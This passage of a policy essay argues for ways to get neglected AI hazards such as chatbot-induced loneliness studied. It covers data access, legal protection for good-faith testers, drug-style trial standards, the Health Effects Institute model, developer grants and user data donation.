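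Applicants also have to guess what data a company holds. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns's notes describe these as superficial so far. Researchers have also asked for records of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. For AI, these might be the most valuable records, because they would show what a developer tried and what happened to the people who got each version.

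Outsiders also need a way to check what they receive. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* recounts that academics in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for their data. They had published several papers before anyone discovered that nearly half of the users with known political preferences were missing from it. There is no sign that Facebook did this on purpose. Meta also ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period of its 2020 election project, and reviewers of the research didn't know. A regulator that can inspect the original records could catch both kinds of problem, which academics often can't do with only a copy.

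### Protection for outside testers

Researchers can answer some questions with only a public chatbot and permission to provoke harmful responses from it. Testing whether a chatbot will encourage self-harm may break its terms of use, and the company can close the tester's account or threaten to sue. Social media companies have done both to researchers. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over a report on hate speech, though a judge dismissed the case in 2024. X also told some academics to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* says that Facebook sued New York University's Ad Observatory, but the article it cites describes a threat, not a lawsuit.

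In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and not to close those testers' accounts for breaking the terms of use. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualified, so that a developer couldn't admit only friendly testers. Testers would have to follow rules on reporting what they found and protecting users' privacy.

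Governments already give testers some legal protection, mostly for finding security flaws. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. A test for flattery or racial bias may not count as security research, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Some useful tests are crimes, such as checking whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers do this.

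Legal protection for outside researchers would help most with bias, dangerous advice and memorised books, which they can study without a developer's records. Strauss and colleagues also want to protect companies that share data. That would make developers less afraid of what their records contain, but the protection should cover only the act of sharing. If it also covered the harm the records revealed, injured users would lose their claims when the evidence became available.

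### A duty to study named harms

Legislatures can also require companies to study neglected hazards. The EU's Digital Services Act already makes very large platforms assess their systemic risks every year, including serious effects on users' mental well-being, and pay outside auditors to check their compliance. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the resulting documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. A company can also write such an assessment without running a trial.

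American drug regulation has gone further. In 2007 an analysis suggested that rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, raised the risk of heart attacks. The following year the Food and Drug Administration asked makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a large increase in heart risk. Before approval, a company had to show that the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase, roughly the range of values that fit the data, stayed below 80 percent. After approval, the company might have to run a larger trial to show that the interval stayed below 30 percent.

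This kind of test takes away much of the advantage of a weak study. Suppose a small trial finds no difference in heart risk, but its results are consistent with anything from half the normal risk to double. The company could truthfully announce that it had found no significant harm, but it would fail the regulator's test because it hadn't ruled out a doubling of the risk. Under a similar rule for chatbots, a developer would have to show that six months of use didn't raise loneliness by more than a stated amount, and a survey after one day wouldn't be enough. A penalty for not studying a hazard works much better with a standard like this.

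The diabetes trials also show that naming the harms to study risks missing others. The required measure usually combined heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, but not heart failure. A trial of the drug saxagliptin, with 16,492 patients, found no increase on the main measure, but 3.5 percent of patients on the drug were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 2.8 percent of the others. The researchers noticed because they had recorded more than the main measure required. Another required trial found that a diabetes drug lowered deaths from heart disease, which few people had expected.

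A duty to study loneliness should also require researchers to record other outcomes, such as sleep, schoolwork and friendships, and regulators should regularly revise the list of harms. Drug regulators accept reports of any suspected side effect, even one not previously identified. Trials on this scale would bankrupt a small developer, so the duty would have to depend on how many users a developer has.

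### The Health Effects Institute

A developer that pays for its own hazard studies can choose researchers whose methods suit it. The American car industry offers a possible model for avoiding this. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1977 made manufacturers responsible for checking that new emission controls didn't create unreasonable health risks. In 1980 the manufacturers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up the Health Effects Institute in Boston, and they have split its core funding roughly equally.

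The institute consults both sponsors, along with other groups, when it writes its research plan every five years. A committee of scientists, rather than either sponsor, then chooses among competing proposals and oversees the studies. A second committee, which has no part in that work, reviews each final report and writes a commentary on it. The institute publishes the results whether or not the sponsors like them.

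The institute is best known for settling much of a dispute over soot. Two large studies in the 1990s, one led from Harvard, had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and the EPA relied on them for strict new limits in 1997. Industry groups demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised its subjects confidentiality, but it gave access to a team chosen by the institute. The team audited the records, tried other methods of analysis and in 2000 largely confirmed the findings. Carmakers had paid for about half the institute's budget, though many of them wouldn't have wanted this result.

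The institute has also corrected its own findings. In 2002, researchers on another of its big projects discovered that the default settings of their statistical software had inflated their results. The institute had the work redone and published the new analysis, which lowered the estimated rise in daily deaths for each extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air from 0.41 percent to 0.27 percent.

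Even after the reanalysis, Republicans on the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the same raw data in 2013. Critics on the other side complain that sponsors influence what gets studied even if they can't change the results. An institute half funded by carmakers is unlikely to ask whether cities should have fewer cars, and an AI version might likewise study how to make companion chatbots safer without asking whether teenagers should have them. Speed is also a problem, because the soot reanalysis took about three years and AI models change faster than that.

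An AI institute would also need access to data that scientists can't buy, such as developers' conversation logs. The original institute could often do without this kind of access because scientists can buy a car and measure its exhaust. The AI institute would need a legal right to the data, or developers would have to grant access as a condition of membership.

Money is the easier part. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* reports that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while federal grants for studying misinformation came to $267 million over four years. Most of Meta's spending had nothing to do with harm, but one percent of the total would have been $438 million. The institute would have to distribute such sums carefully, because funding whoever already publishes most can strengthen an existing bias.

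### Grants from the developers

Developers have begun paying outsiders to study some neglected hazards. In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health, with individual grants of up to $100,000. It suggested topics such as how people express distress in different languages, how chatbots should talk to grieving users, and whether safeguards work when people use slang. Applicants could propose other topics, but OpenAI chose which proposals to fund.

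Most of the suggested topics concern how a chatbot should respond to distress, and few concern whether long use causes it. The grants are also small for studying whether it does. At the rate OpenAI and MIT paid their volunteers, $100,000 would pay about 150 teenagers for six months and leave nothing for staff. The call was for work OpenAI could use in its own safety efforts, such as datasets and tests, and it included little about who controls publication. Grantees need a written right to publish without approval and a promise that an unwelcome early result won't end their funding.

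In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, which chose the projects through its existing process. OpenAI therefore gave outsiders more money and freedom to study alignment, which its own researchers already study heavily, than to study mental health. It could fund mental health research the same way. Anthropic also chose the subject for its Economic Futures Program, which began in 2025 and offers grants of up to $50,000 for research on AI and the economy.

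### Publishing the questions

Outsiders cannot currently tell whether a developer considered a question and rejected it. A public research agenda would help if it listed the rejected questions along with the chosen ones, and gave reasons.

Medicine offers a partial precedent. Since 2004 the James Lind Alliance in Britain has brought patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition, and has published longer lists of the questions they considered. In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared these priorities with registered trials. Drugs made up 18 percent of the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted studied, 37 percent of those in non-commercial trials and 86 percent of those in commercial trials. The lists didn't force anyone to change what they studied, but they let researchers measure the difference.

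If a company published the research questions it had rejected, plaintiffs could use the list as evidence that it had considered hazards and ignored them. Its lawyers would probably discourage staff from proposing such questions. It would be safer for an outside body to collect questions from users, doctors and campaigners, and send the most important to developers. Each developer would have to state within a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, whether it had studied the question, planned to, or declined to. The question would then be on record even if the developer's employees did not feel able to propose it. A developer could still give the same vague reason every time it declined, but a regulator or journalist could count how often it did so.

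### Research by campaigners and users

Outsiders can do some of the missing studies. In 2025 two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adults pose as children on Character.AI. They recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours, or about one every four and a half minutes. This shows what the bots could say to a child, but not how often real children saw such things, since the testers were looking for harmful responses.

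Campaigners could make this kind of work more persuasive by following the example of people near refineries who sampled the air with buckets. Frickel and colleagues explain that these campaigners had their samples analysed by the same laboratory method that regulators use, so a government laboratory could test the bucket and campaigners could answer the charge that it had contaminated the samples. Campaigners testing chatbots could likewise agree with academics beforehand on what counts as harmful and have strangers score the transcripts. But even credible air readings mostly led companies and regulators to look for isolated malfunctions, and they seldom asked whether normal operation was dangerous. A developer can respond just as narrowly by blocking the particular conversations that campaigners publish.

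Users can also donate their own records, for example by downloading their ChatGPT histories and giving them to a university along with monthly answers to a loneliness questionnaire. A few hundred volunteers could provide evidence on dependence without the developer's permission. They wouldn't be typical users, because people who worry about their chatbot use, or are proud of it, are more likely to volunteer. The histories also don't show which experiments the company was running on them. Still, this is probably the cheapest way to begin, and regulators could use the early results to decide which company records to demand.

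### Privacy, security and partisan agendas

Developers have good reason to be wary of giving researchers users' conversations. The scandal that led social media companies to restrict researchers' access began with an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, who collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users and passed much of it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't post on Facebook. And if a researcher carelessly published conversations about weapons or hacking, readers could learn how to get round a model's safeguards.

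These are reasons to control access, and institutions already know how to control it. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyse sensitive records in secure rooms without taking copies away. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* suggests similar rooms for technology data, where an independent board would decide who may enter. European privacy regulators don't treat privacy as a reason to skip the work. EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) says that data protection measures can help a platform reduce systemic risks, and that a platform that finds such a risk will probably also have to assess the danger to personal data. Secure access costs more than sending a file and slows the research.

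The people who want hazards studied have interests of their own. A group that campaigns against companion chatbots will propose studies likely to find harm, and a group worried about extinction will want the money spent on controlling future systems. Campaigners can also frighten researchers away from a topic, as animal rights activists have done, so a psychologist who suspected that chatbots help some isolated teenagers might avoid studying whether they do.

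No selection committee will be free of such loyalties, so it makes more sense to include people with opposing ones. For the loneliness trial, a developer and its critics could agree beforehand on the questionnaire, the length of the study and how large an effect would count as harm. A team that neither side employs could then run the trial and publish whatever it finds. If the two sides can't agree on that threshold, the team can publish both thresholds in advance and report the result against each.
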